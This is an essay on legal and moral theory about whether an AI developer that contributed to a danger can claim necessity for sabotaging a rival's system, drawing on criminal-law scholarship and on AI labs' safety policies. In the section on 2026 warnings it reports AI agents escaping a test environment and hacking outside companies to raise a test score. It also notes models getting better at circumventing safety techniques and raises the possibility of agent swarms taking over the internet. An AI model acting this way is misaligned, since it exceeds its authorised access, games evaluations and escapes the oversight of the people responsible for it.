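Even if a rival relied on the developer's work, the rival decided to build the dangerous system. Criminal courts often hold that one person's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation from another person's earlier act. If the camper driver had left a can of petrol at a campsite and a stranger had used it to start the forest fire, most people would blame the stranger. A developer could similarly argue that it published a training method and the rival alone chose to use it without safeguards.

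That argument is weaker if the rival did what the developer should have guarded against. If the rival stole the developer's model, for example, it did so freely, but security measures exist to prevent such theft. Anthropic's policy recommends that, at higher levels of capability, developers protect their models even against well-resourced attackers, but the company does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. A developer that knew a determined thief could take its model would have trouble denying any responsibility for the theft.

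The rival's choice may also have been less free than it looks, and a developer that says competition left it no choice cannot easily argue otherwise. Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment by pointing to pressure from competitors. If that pressure is strong enough to explain Anthropic's conduct, it may also explain a rival's, and Anthropic was one of the companies putting pressure on its rivals.

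Competitive pressure may explain why a rival trained a larger model sooner than it wanted to, but it does not necessarily explain why the rival let AI systems design their successors without human supervision, if it could have kept the supervisors and still competed. The judge should look for records of that decision. An email in which the rival's managers proposed dropping supervision because the developer was three months ahead would connect the two companies' conduct. Without such evidence, the developer's best answer to the claim that it contributed to the danger is probably that the rival acted freely.

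### The developer's defences

Developers may also argue that the danger would have arisen without them. Several companies and governments can build powerful AI, and if one company declines, investors can fund another and researchers can work there. Amodei considers it infeasible to stop AI development and argues that choosing not to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian states. If somebody else would have done the same work just as quickly, the developer did not make the danger arrive any sooner.

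Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable for companies to build. That argument is stronger on what governments can do than on what one company caused. The developer's defence is weakest on timing. The developer must show that someone else would have made the same advance about as soon, which requires evidence of how close its competitors were. A company whose models were regularly six months ahead of everyone else's would struggle to show this.

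Claiming that the technology was inevitable also undermines the necessity claim. If another company always takes the place of one that stands aside, another will presumably take the place of the rival whose data centre the developer disabled, and the emergency act would have achieved very little. The developer could reconcile the two positions by showing that many companies were doing the work it had done, but only this rival was attempting the dangerous experiment. That claim is about two particular projects, so it is much easier to test than a claim that a whole technology was inevitable.

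A related defence is that a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds. Anthropic's policy defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given those that other systems "unavoidably" pose. The total risk is what matters to the public, and if five companies already sell a similar model, a sixth may add little to it. Withdrawing the sixth might only leave the market to less careful firms. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must publish a report describing its competitors' models and its own efforts to encourage regulation. Its board and an independent trust that helps govern the company must both approve the report.

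The argument works for measuring one company's effect, since asking how many months A added is also a marginal question, but not for measuring everyone's responsibility. In the example, A and B could each truthfully admit to adding three months, while nobody took responsibility for the other six. A company can also keep its added risk low by taking many small steps, each only slightly beyond what its competitors already sell, while the total risk keeps rising. Few people would accept a laboratory's defence that its virus containment was no leakier than that of another laboratory across town.

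Williams and Freund note that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk, even when that is false. Anthropic's risk reports could still be valuable evidence, because the company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. Such an acknowledgment would give a judge a dated statement of how the company saw its own part in the danger.

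The developer may accept that it added to the danger but argue that its safety research removed more. This defence is strongest when other companies have used the research. Anthropic (2026), in the announcement of its revised policy, said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies built comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. Capable AI may also be one of the best defences against dangerous AI, so the research that created the danger could also have helped to reduce it.

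Whether this offset counts depends on the legal question. If the only question is whether a person contributed to a danger, the law does not obviously allow them to subtract the good they did. The camper driver would still have started this fire if he had spent ten years as a volunteer firefighter. The offset is a stronger argument when the judge must decide whether a contribution was substantial, or whether the developer behaved reasonably. Even then, the benefit must reduce the particular danger in the case. Safety methods that the rival ignored did not make its experiment safer. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline.

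### Joining the race to influence it

Anthropic's founders made the more ambitious argument that joining the race would make the whole race safer. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondered whether he should work in the field at all. He concluded that the danger depended heavily on how people built the technology. In his view, a careful company could develop safeguards for others to copy, attract talented staff and push its competitors to match its standards. He calls this a "race to the top" and believes it has made AI safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

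As an example, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety policies after 2023 is stronger evidence for his view, because outsiders can check it. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

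But the same strategy requires speed. Amodei says the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and a company stays in the lead by improving its models. Anthropic also said in February 2026 that parts of its original plan had not worked. Its capability thresholds had not created the agreement about risks it hoped for, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic's influence can also weaken other companies' safety commitments, if those that copied its pause commitment now copy its decision to drop it.

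The argument from influence is also hard to combine with the argument from marginal risk, because a company that says it changes how its competitors behave cannot treat the risks they pose as unavoidable. If competitors followed its good example, they probably also hurried because it did. A judge should credit the developer with specific improvements it caused at other companies, and hold it responsible for specific cases in which competitors hurried or cut corners because of it.

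A developer that sincerely joined the race to make it safer may have been less at fault than one that joined for money, but it may have contributed just as much to the danger. In the Impregilo tribunal's view, Argentina's well-intended policies still contributed to its economic crisis.

### What developers knew, and when

Where fault or foresight matters, the judge needs to know when the developer recognized the danger. In 2023 Amodei and three other Anthropic founders signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). He also warned Congress that year that AI might enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years.

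In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic came closer to predicting the emergency itself. Williams and Freund quote a clause about an "extreme emergency" in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it. The company might then loosen its own restrictions if AI could help in the defence. This clause would interest a court that applied *Perka* or a similar foreseeability test, because it shows that Anthropic had imagined a rival creating an emergency. But the company was considering relaxing rules it had set for itself, which does not show that it foresaw breaking the law. In a later version of the policy, it said it would press the US government to act.

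The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In June, Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated "slowdown or pause", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist proposed an international body with power to slow AI development. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* that, in the same fortnight, Anthropic released its most capable public model yet and both companies confidentially filed to sell shares.

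In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement that Mowshowitz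 reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might at some point need to slow the pace of AI, and offering to help develop ways to do so.

By September the warnings had become specific. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the entire internet. He asked companies and governments to slow AI development. The same month, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In October the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told them that its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

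Amodei's November essay set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

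The statement is useful mainly as a list of accusations to check against Anthropic's own documents. The number and fame of its signatories would not prove that Anthropic contributed to a particular danger, and some of them also run or founded other AI companies. The documents confirm that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, but "quietly" is an exaggeration, because the company announced the new policy and published its reasons. In his November essay, Amodei defends the company's record. He admits to many mistakes but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

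### Whether calling for restraint helps the developer

A company's public call to slow down AI development reduces its contribution to the danger only if somebody slows down because of it. The call therefore does very little to help the company under a rule like California's, which does not mention fault. Where fault matters, the call is evidence that the company foresaw the danger, as any other warning would be, but it may also show that the company was trying to deal with the danger responsibly.

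Anthropic could say that it acted as a reasonable company would in a race. If slowing down alone would only let less careful competitors get ahead, it makes sense to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Critics answer that a company gives up nothing by asking. The Next Web suggests that warnings may protect the companies' reputations, since they can later say they warned everyone without having slowed down.

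Both readings fit the public statements, so a judge should look at what the developer did against its own interest, regardless of what its competitors were doing. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. It also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes accept a loss on principle, but it concerned a different danger. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack is more relevant, but it followed an incident that OpenAI had caused.

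The evidence on the pace of development is less favourable. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down alone. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion two months after Amodei called for slower progress. A developer that cited its call for restraint as evidence of care would have to explain why it was preparing to expand so quickly, although raising money does not prove that a company will use it recklessly.

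Anthropic made one conditional promise that a judge could test. Under the February policy, if it has or is about to have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that situation, the objection that slowing down would just let others take the lead does not apply. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, so the judge would need the version in force at the time, along with the company's internal assessments of its lead. If these showed that Anthropic was well ahead and kept developing without a strong argument that the risk was contained, its public calls for restraint would count against it.

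Such calls may still help the developer show that it had no lawful alternative, which is a separate requirement of necessity. A record of asking governments to restrain everyone, including itself, is evidence that it tried a lawful route. That evidence is stronger if the developer asked for a rule that would have stopped the rival in time, and weaker if it lobbied against one.

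## Deciding whether earlier fault removes the defence or is punished separately

If the evidence shows that a developer was at fault in helping create the danger, a court could refuse its necessity claim for that reason, or accept the claim and punish the earlier fault separately. Under American law, the claim mostly fails. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most criminal-law theorists prefer separate punishment, but Christopher sides with the law.

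### Robinson's case against a bar

Robinson starts from the view that once the forest is on fire, society wants a firebreak to protect the village, no matter who burns it. A court that convicts the driver of arson for burning the field is punishing him for helping the village.

Barring the defence would also entitle the neighbour to stop the driver, even if the neighbour cares more about his wheat than about the village. A passer-by who helped would be justified in burning one end of the field while the driver committed a crime by burning the other. Worse, Christopher (2011) suggests in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, the passer-by might not be allowed to help at all, because helping with an unjustified act is generally unjustified too. Likewise, barring the defence could make outside engineers afraid to help a developer shut down a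 rival's system, even to save a city.

Robinson's argument about incentives is weaker. He thinks a driver who expects a conviction for arson may be less willing to save the village. Christopher replies that the driver has a strong reason to save it under either rule, because he could face homicide charges if the villagers died. That is true if the police are likely to trace the fire to him. A driver who could leave unnoticed would be safer doing nothing, and barring the defence would give him one more reason to leave.

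Under Robinson's alternative, the driver keeps his defence for burning the field, and the court looks back to the moment when he started the forest fire. It asks what he was thinking then about the harm he later did, which was the burning of the field:

- If he started the fire so that the field would have to burn, he is guilty of intentionally burning it.
- If he knew there was a serious risk that somebody would have to burn it, he is guilty of recklessly burning it.
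- If he did not know but should have, he is guilty only if the law punishes negligent burning.
- If even a careful person would not have foreseen it, he answers only for the forest.

It does not matter who burns the field. If firefighters do it, the man who schemed for that result is still guilty.

Robinson argues that courts already reason this way. He imagines a trained mechanic who takes her car out although its accelerator has been sticking. It jams at full throttle, and she kills four schoolchildren. She could do nothing at the moment of the collision, but she is guilty because she chose to set out. He also cites *David v. Larochelle* (1936), a Massachusetts civil case about a sheriff who left the name and time off a court summons and then arrested a man for failing to appear. The court held that the arrest was lawful, but as Robinson reads the decision, the sheriff was still liable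 for his careless paperwork.

### Robinson's doubts about his own proposal

Robinson drafted a statute to put this into effect and spent much of his article asking whether it could work. Jurors would have to decide what the defendant had earlier thought about an event that had not yet happened. He cites a study in which individual jurors understood only 53% of their instructions. But he found that researchers mostly blamed legal jargon, poor organisation and spoken delivery, not the difficulty of the ideas.

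Robinson worried more about proof. Jurors can infer that a man who sets fire to a field meant to burn it, but they can't tell from his driving a camper with a bad muffler whether he was thinking of firebreaks. A legislature could make prosecution easier by presuming the guilty state of mind unless the defendant disproved it, but the U.S. Supreme Court requires prosecutors to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Robinson considered creating a new offence to avoid this requirement, with lack of fault as a defence for the accused to prove, but he thought jurors would find it artificial and hard to apply. He concluded that American law on the subject would remain either unjust or unworkable.

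Proof is less of a problem for a company than for a lone driver. A developer's decisions are recorded in memos, board papers and safety assessments, most of them dated. If its managers discussed whether they might one day have to disable a rival, there is probably a record of it.

### Alexander on judging each act at its own time

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander thinks there is no theoretical problem to solve. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2011), he gives the example of Alice, who hates a farmer called Ben. She blows up a dam upstream of both his farm and a town, while standing next to a valve that can divert the river onto the farm. As the water heads for the town, she opens the valve and floods Ben's land.

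Opening the valve was right, and Alexander thinks Alice was arguably obliged to do it, because the law can require people to rescue those they have put in danger. But she had already committed a wrong by blowing up the dam to flood the farm, and saving the town does not cancel that wrong. The court should judge the two acts separately and hold her culpable only for blowing up the dam.

Robinson would also convict Alice, but he and Alexander disagree about whether the outcome matters. For Robinson, the later harm is part of the crime, so the man who schemed to have the field burned is guilty of burning it. Alexander thinks results make no difference to culpability, which depends on the risks people believe they are creating and their reasons for creating them. A man who lights a forest fire to destroy his neighbour's wheat is just as culpable if rain puts it out. A driver who never noticed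 the sparks did not believe he was creating a risk, so on this view he is not culpable.

Alexander's view has an advantage in AI cases because a court could judge a developer's decision to train a model by what the developer believed at the time, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe followed. The developer's reasons would also count, so one that accepted a 10% risk of disaster for profit would be more culpable than one that accepted the same risk because it honestly believed a more dangerous company would otherwise take the lead.

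### DeGirolami's case for a bar

DeGirolami defends the intuition behind the bar. He thinks a court leaves out something essential if it only compares the harm done with the harm avoided. Calling an act justified means that it was not wrongful and deserves no punishment, and a crime that caused the emergency bears on whether that is true.

DeGirolami adapts his main example from a Massachusetts appeal that he argued for the prosecution. Joe and Jane return to Joe's home after drinking heavily, and she suffers a head wound that will not stop bleeding. She says he stabbed her with a broken bottle, and he says she fell against a table. Joe cannot find a phone and his neighbours are no help, so he drives her to hospital drunk. When prosecutors charge him with drunk driving, he pleads necessity. DeGirolami thinks it should matter whether Joe stabbed her.

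The bar he proposes is much narrower than Colorado's or California's. It is a presumption against the defence, and it applies only if the defendant's criminal conduct directly caused the emergency and was purposeful, knowing or reckless. The defendant can rebut it by producing some evidence of any one of these:

- He did not engage in such conduct.
- The conduct did not directly cause the emergency.
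- The harm he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did.

The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the emergency act was not justified.

The bar has little effect in the most serious cases because of its exception for a much greater harm. A village clearly outweighs a wheat field, so even a man who started the forest fire on purpose could rebut the presumption, though the jury might still hold his scheme against him. A developer with evidence that it had prevented human extinction would rebut it as easily.

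It is also unclear what the bar achieves. It applies only where the earlier conduct was a crime, and prosecutors can charge that crime anyway. If Joe stabbed Jane, he faces a conviction for assault whether or not he has a defence to drunk driving. The bar would add a second conviction, for the drive that may have saved her life. DeGirolami answers that wrongful conduct deserves punishment, not praise, and that calling the drive justified would praise Joe for rescuing his own victim. But a court can acquit him without praising him. Ferzan, in *Provocateurs*, argues that someone who has created a danger is morally required to avert it. The law must therefore give that person a defence, even if courts reserve the word "justified" for acts that deserve credit.

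### When the claimant provoked the danger

Ferzan largely agrees with Alexander about fires and floods, but not about fights. She discusses a judge's hypothetical in which a white supremacist shouts racial abuse at the funeral of an African-American civil rights leader. The mourners rush at him, and he shoots several dead. The mourners were wrong to attack him, but most people would say he had no right to shoot.

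Alexander's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. He thinks a person who provokes an attack with taunts may still defend himself, because taunting is less culpable than responding to taunts with deadly force. Ferzan replies that someone who knowingly and unjustifiably creates a risk of being attacked gives up the right to use force against that attack. She does not extend this rule to necessity, because starting a forest fire has no such effect on the rights of the driver and his neighbour.

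The distinction would matter to a developer that had goaded a rival. If it taunted the rival into hacking its servers, hoping for a pretext to destroy the rival's servers, then on Ferzan's view it would lose the right to strike back. Its taunts might instead push the rival into releasing an untested system that endangered the public. Ferzan compares this kind of case to *Othello*, in which Iago's lies lead Othello to kill Desdemona. If Iago could have stopped the killing, he would have had a duty to. The developer would similarly keep its defence for protecting the public, but would answer separately for provoking the rival.

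### Contrived defences

Some people create an emergency so that they can claim a defence. Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, ask whether a court should judge such a person's acts one by one or as steps in a plan. Burning the field looks permissible on its own, but it is part of a wicked plan if the driver started the forest fire so that he could burn the field. They favour judging the steps by the plan. As Christopher explains, they follow the German theorist Joachim Hruschka, who argued that people have a duty not to create situations that would require them to break the law.

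But the village still needs saving. If the driver's plan makes it wrong for him to burn the field, his neighbour is allowed to stop him, and Robinson's objection to the bar applies again.

Finkelstein and Katz also point out that basing guilt on the earlier act works poorly for crimes that consist of doing a particular thing rather than causing a result. Burglary requires a person to enter a building, and a man who has himself hypnotised so that he will burgle a jeweller's shop does not enter the shop by visiting the hypnotist. Arson causes less trouble, because starting the forest fire can be a cause of the damage to the field. Hacking is more like burglary, because it includes accessing a computer without authorisation, and a developer does not do that by publishing a training method. Robinson's draft statute avoids the problem by making it enough to cause the circumstances that justify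 the later act, but a court would need such a statute to use his solution.

Christopher raises a more basic puzzle about a man who taunts an enemy into attacking him so that he can kill the enemy in self-defence. The taunt and the killing are each lawful on their own, and the man intends to stay within the law. If he keeps his defence but is still guilty of murder, he is guilty because he sought a defence. Christopher thinks the law can explain this by treating the man as having intended to kill if attacked. But he argues that the theorists' approach would still let many schemers escape, and that refusing them the defence works better.

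Robinson answers the puzzle by arguing that a lawful act can become criminal because of the intention behind it. Carrying tools, for example, can amount to attempted burglary if the person intends to use them to commit one. He also imagines a man who writes to a violent acquaintance, falsely claiming to have the acquaintance's stolen watch, to provoke an attack and kill him in self-defence. Sending the letter is not otherwise a crime, but Robinson would convict the sender of murder, or at least attempted murder.

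Christopher's further objection applies only to self-defence. Suppose A frightens B with a fake gun, B reaches for a real one, and A shoots B as planned. If A's shot was justified, a bystander who knew everything would have to side with A against B. Christopher accepts that Robinson's approach gives better results in firebreak cases. The objection is therefore strongest against a developer that pleads self-defence after tricking a rival into attacking it, and weaker against one that pleads necessity.

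Christopher points out that the theory about plans gives contradictory answers about some threats. Finkelstein and Katz suggest that carrying out a threat may be permissible, even if the act would otherwise be wrong, if the threat was part of a legitimate plan to deter wrongdoing. Suppose a developer announces that it will disable any rival that trains a model above a certain size. It expects the threat to deter most rivals but hopes that one will defy it and give it an excuse to attack. The attack would then both carry out a deterrent threat and exploit a contrived defence.

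### Three fire-setters compared

Imagine three drivers who each burn the field and save the village. The first started the forest fire so that the field would have to burn. The second had seen sparks for weeks and realised that a fire might force somebody to burn a field, but kept driving. The third never noticed the sparks, though a careful driver would have.

| Theory | Deliberate | Reckless | Careless |
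|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | Keeps the defence; guilty of intentionally burning the field because he started the fire | Keeps the defence; guilty of recklessly burning the field | Keeps the defence; guilty of a negligence offence at most |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Keeps the defence; culpable for starting the fire | Keeps the defence; culpable for the risk he knowingly took | Keeps the defence; not culpable, because he was unaware of the risk |
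| DeGirolami | Presumption against the defence, which he can rebut because the village far outweighs the field | The same, if his driving was criminal | No presumption |
| Finkelstein and Katz | Loses the defence | Probably loses it, because he foresaw the choice | Probably keeps it, because he had no plan and foresaw nothing |

Under all of these theories, prosecutors can charge the deliberate fire-setter with burning the forest. The theories differ more over the reckless driver, who is the closest to a frontier developer because a company that publishes warnings about AI and keeps building it foresees a danger it does not want.

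Most developers would resemble a slightly different reckless driver, who foresaw a forest fire but not that he might have to burn a field as a firebreak. Robinson would not convict him of recklessly burning the field, because he was unaware of that risk. His main offence would be recklessly burning the forest. Similarly, a developer that foresaw a catastrophe, but not that it would have to sabotage anyone, could be punished for creating the danger only if doing so was itself an offence.

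### Dangers that a developer created lawfully

Training a frontier model is not ordinarily a crime, unlike burning down a forest. Suppose a developer publishes a training method, aware that a careless rival might misuse it. Two years later, a rival uses it to build a system that is about to kill many people, and the developer wrecks the rival's data centre in time to prevent the deaths.

If publishing the method broke no law, Robinson's general rule could still let a court punish the developer, because the rule does not require the earlier conduct to be criminal in itself. The court could convict the developer of recklessly damaging property if the developer had realised, when it published the method, that it might have to wreck a data centre, and had no good reason to take that risk. That conviction would cover the damage to the computers but not the danger to millions of people that the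 developer helped create.

Because it does not matter who burns the field, the rule would also apply to the developer's competitors. A competitor that had helped create the danger with the same foresight would also be guilty of the damage to the data centre, although it never touched it. This result avoids singling out the company that acted, but a jury might find it hard to accept.

Robinson's draft statute lets defendants justify their earlier conduct as well as the later act, so the developer could also plead necessity for helping to create the risk. It might argue that it published the method so that safety researchers could study it, or that it stayed in the race to keep a reckless company from winning. The court would then have to weigh the good and harm of several years of AI development as well as the night of sabotage.

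DeGirolami's presumption would not apply, however reckless the developer had been, because only criminal conduct triggers it and the developer committed no crime. Even if publishing the method had been a crime, the developer could argue that the rival's decision, not the publication, directly caused the emergency. So although DeGirolami defends the bar, a developer would do better under his version than under California's.

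Alexander could call the developer culpable without finding a crime, because he thinks culpability depends on the developer's beliefs and reasons. But a court cannot convict anyone of culpability alone. The rival's part in the danger is also a problem because, as Ferzan acknowledges, it is hard to say how far people are responsible for making it more likely that others will do wrong. She asks why Stieg Larsson is not to blame if a reader commits sadistic crimes after reading one of his thrillers, but she does not fully answer. A developer that publishes a dangerous method has a weaker excuse than the novelist if it knew which rival was likely to misuse the method and how.

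The developer could therefore escape punishment altogether under both Robinson's approach and DeGirolami's. California's rule would prevent this, because a substantial contribution to the peril defeats the defence even if the contribution was lawful. But it would convict the developer only for the act that saved people, while an equally reckless competitor that had done nothing would face no charge.

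### Whether a new offence would close the gap

Prosecutors may already be able to charge a developer with reckless endangerment, which the Model Penal Code defines as a misdemeanour of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. To convict a developer of an offence like this, they would have to prove that the risk was unjustifiable, even though the government had allowed and perhaps subsidised it. They would also have to connect the danger to the developer and not only to its rival. Even if they succeeded, a misdemeanour conviction would be minor for conduct that endangered millions of people.

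A legislature could instead create a serious offence of knowingly exposing the public to an unjustifiable risk of mass death by developing AI. A court following Robinson would then have an earlier crime to punish, and a court following DeGirolami would have criminal conduct to trigger the presumption. Reckless developers that never took emergency action would be liable too. The offence would need to follow Alexander in treating the wrong as complete once the developer takes the risk. If it required deaths, a developer whose sabotage prevented them could not be guilty of it.

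An unjustifiable risk would be hard to define. Every frontier developer can say that it is more careful than whoever would replace it, and a jury would have little basis for judging that claim. A definite rule, such as a ban on training models above a set level of capability without an approved safety plan, would be easier to enforce. But a developer that had obtained approval and followed its plan would have committed no crime, even if the danger came from the approved work. That may be fair, provided that the developer had not misled the government, because the government would share responsibility for a risk it had approved.

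Another approach is to punish the failure to deal with a danger, as the law on fires does. Robinson cites a Model Penal Code provision under which people who start a fire, even lawfully, commit a misdemeanour if they know it is endangering lives and fail to take reasonable steps to put it out. A similar law for AI could require a developer that learns of a grave danger it helped create to warn the authorities at once and help them contain it. Prosecutors would need to prove only what the developer knew and then failed to do, not that the original research was reckless. The law would punish a developer for keeping quiet until sabotage was the only option left, but not for creating the danger.

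The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for conduct that was legal when it took place, so none of these laws could cover models a company had already trained or methods it had already published. Making developers pay damages would not fill the gap under DeGirolami's theory, because owing someone money does not make the earlier conduct a crime. A developer whose main contribution to the peril was a breakthrough it published years before the law changed would keep its defence and might face no separate punishment.

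## Weighing the moral claims of rivals and of the people to be saved

Whether a developer may act to stop a danger it helped create is also a moral question, and the moral answer may differ from the legal one. A legislature might refuse the camper driver a defence because juries cannot tell honest rescuers from schemers, even though everyone agrees that he ought to burn the field.

### The people who would be saved

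The main moral argument against a bar is that it would harm the villagers, who did not neglect the muffler. If the driver's carelessness means he must not burn the field, they lose their homes, while he may lose nothing.

A defender of the bar could answer that the driver can still burn the field and accept his conviction. But this answer concedes the moral point, since it assumes he ought to burn it.

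The argument puts the driver in the same position as a hiker who came upon the fire, so he must still meet the other requirements of necessity. The neighbour is as innocent as the villagers, so their innocence alone cannot justify destroying his crop. The justification also depends on how much more they stand to lose than he does.

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have never built or invested in AI. Forbidding the only effective rescue would make them suffer for the developer's fault. But the rival's customers may be innocent too. A hospital that relies on the rival's model to read scans has done nothing to deserve losing it, and the developer has to weigh that loss.

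### When the claimant also gains

Suppose the fire threatens only the driver's camper, which is worth more than the wheat. Burning the field would reduce the total loss, but the neighbour would suffer for the driver's carelessness. With no innocent people to save, barring the driver from invoking necessity seems fair. The bar seems harsher if the driver's life is at stake. Most people would probably let him burn some wheat to escape, but few would let him burn down an occupied house.

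If the camper is parked in the village, the driver saves both himself and others. We can reasonably leave his own stake out of the comparison. Even without the camper, the village outweighs the field, so he may still act.

For a developer, this means ignoring the lives of its staff and the value of its business. That changes almost nothing if the danger is human extinction, but it could change the answer in a smaller emergency. Suppose a rival's AI agents are about to erase the developer's research and cut off a small town's water for a day, and the developer can stop them only by destroying a year of the rival's work. If the developer's research does not count, a day without water may not be enough to justify destroying the rival's work.

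If a developer gains market share by acting against a rival in an emergency, that gain should never count in favour of the act, because it does not prevent any harm. The gain does not make the rescue wrong either, since it leaves the people saved no worse off. But it is a reason to doubt the developer's judgment of how serious the danger was, and to look closely at its methods. If locking the rival out of its computers for six weeks would have worked as well as wrecking them, the developer had no moral reason to wreck them.

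### Forfeiture and responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common explanations of why harming someone can be permissible. Under a lesser-evil justification, the person harmed keeps the right not to be harmed, but a much greater good outweighs it. The neighbour keeps this right, which is why many people think the driver owes him compensation. Under a liability justification, the person has no such right in the circumstances. For example, an attacker whose victim injures him in self-defence has no grounds for complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back.

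Many philosophers explain liability by forfeiture, which means losing a right or claim through one's own conduct. Under these theories, a person usually forfeits protection against harm. The driver's carelessness may mean that the villagers could burn his camper to make the firebreak without wronging him. It does not follow that he loses permission to save them, so forfeiture does not by itself support barring his claim of necessity. Even the provocateur in Ferzan's funeral example loses only the right to defend himself.

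Jeff McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that people can become liable without being at fault. He imagines a careful motorist whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up with him inside. McMahan thinks she may do so without wronging him, because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk to others, while she exposed him to no comparable risk.

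McMahan contrasts the motorist with a man whose mobile phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The man is about to make a call that will kill someone, but he is not liable, because making a call is not a risky kind of act and he cannot know about the bomb. On McMahan's account, a person is liable if they are morally responsible, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. Liability increases with responsibility, and fault increases both. McMahan writes about killing but says much of the argument also applies to lesser harms.

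A mathematician whose seemingly harmless theorem later helps someone build a dangerous AI system is like the man with the phone. A frontier developer is like the motorist, except that people inside these companies have estimated that the risk of catastrophe is far higher than the risk of an ordinary drive.

A developer that joined the race to make it safer might say that it had a better reason than a motorist going to the shops. McMahan considers a similar case, in which the runaway vehicle is an ambulance on its way to an accident. He doubts that the driver's good purpose protects her. He sees no principled line between her and someone driving a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet, and none of them would be justified in doing what will kill the pedestrian.

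People can also be liable for threats that others carry out. McMahan's example is an official whose misleading legal arguments allow interrogators to torture suspects. But a murderer's mother is not liable for his crimes, although he would not exist without her. McMahan does not offer a general test for telling such cases apart. A developer that knew how a reckless rival would use its training method seems closer to the official than to the mother.

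Critics reply that taking an ordinary risk and having bad luck is too little reason for someone to lose their life. Some add that the pedestrian also knew the roads were dangerous. Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving is so beneficial overall that nobody has a right against other people doing it. For that argument to help a developer, frontier AI would have to be worth the risk for the people exposed to it, and critics of the technology deny that it is. The first objection is also weaker when the loss is a company's hardware instead of the motorist's life.

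McMahan thinks that if two motorists take the same risk and only one loses control, only that one is liable. A developer could similarly argue that it and its rival took the same risk, and only the rival's system went wrong. But the motorists' risks were separate. A developer is more like a motorist who forced the other car off the road if the rival used its methods or hurried because of its releases.

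### Who should bear the cost

If responsibility for a danger is a reason to bear the cost of stopping it, a contributor with several effective ways to act should try them in this order:

1. Sacrifice its own project. The company can agree to this loss, so it does not have to override a rival's rights.
2. Burden rivals that also contributed. They have less ground for complaint than an outsider, up to a limit that depends on their responsibility.
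3. Burden bystanders, and only if the harm averted is much greater than the harm done to them.

Suppose a rival has lost control of an AI system, and the developer can stop it in three ways. It can shut down a network that both companies use, ruining its own project and losing $3 billion. It can disable the rival's data centre, costing the rival $2 billion. Or it can cut the region's electricity, costing local businesses $1 billion. If only the total loss mattered, the developer should cut the electricity, but if responsibility matters, it should shut down the network and take the largest loss itself.

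McMahan's theory does not always place the burden on the developer first. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that if several people are responsible for a threat and the burden of stopping it cannot be divided, the most responsible person should bear all of it. A rival that recklessly removed human supervision may be far more responsible than a developer that published a useful paper. But a developer that decides its rival is more to blame is judging its own case, and would be more credible if it had already given something up.

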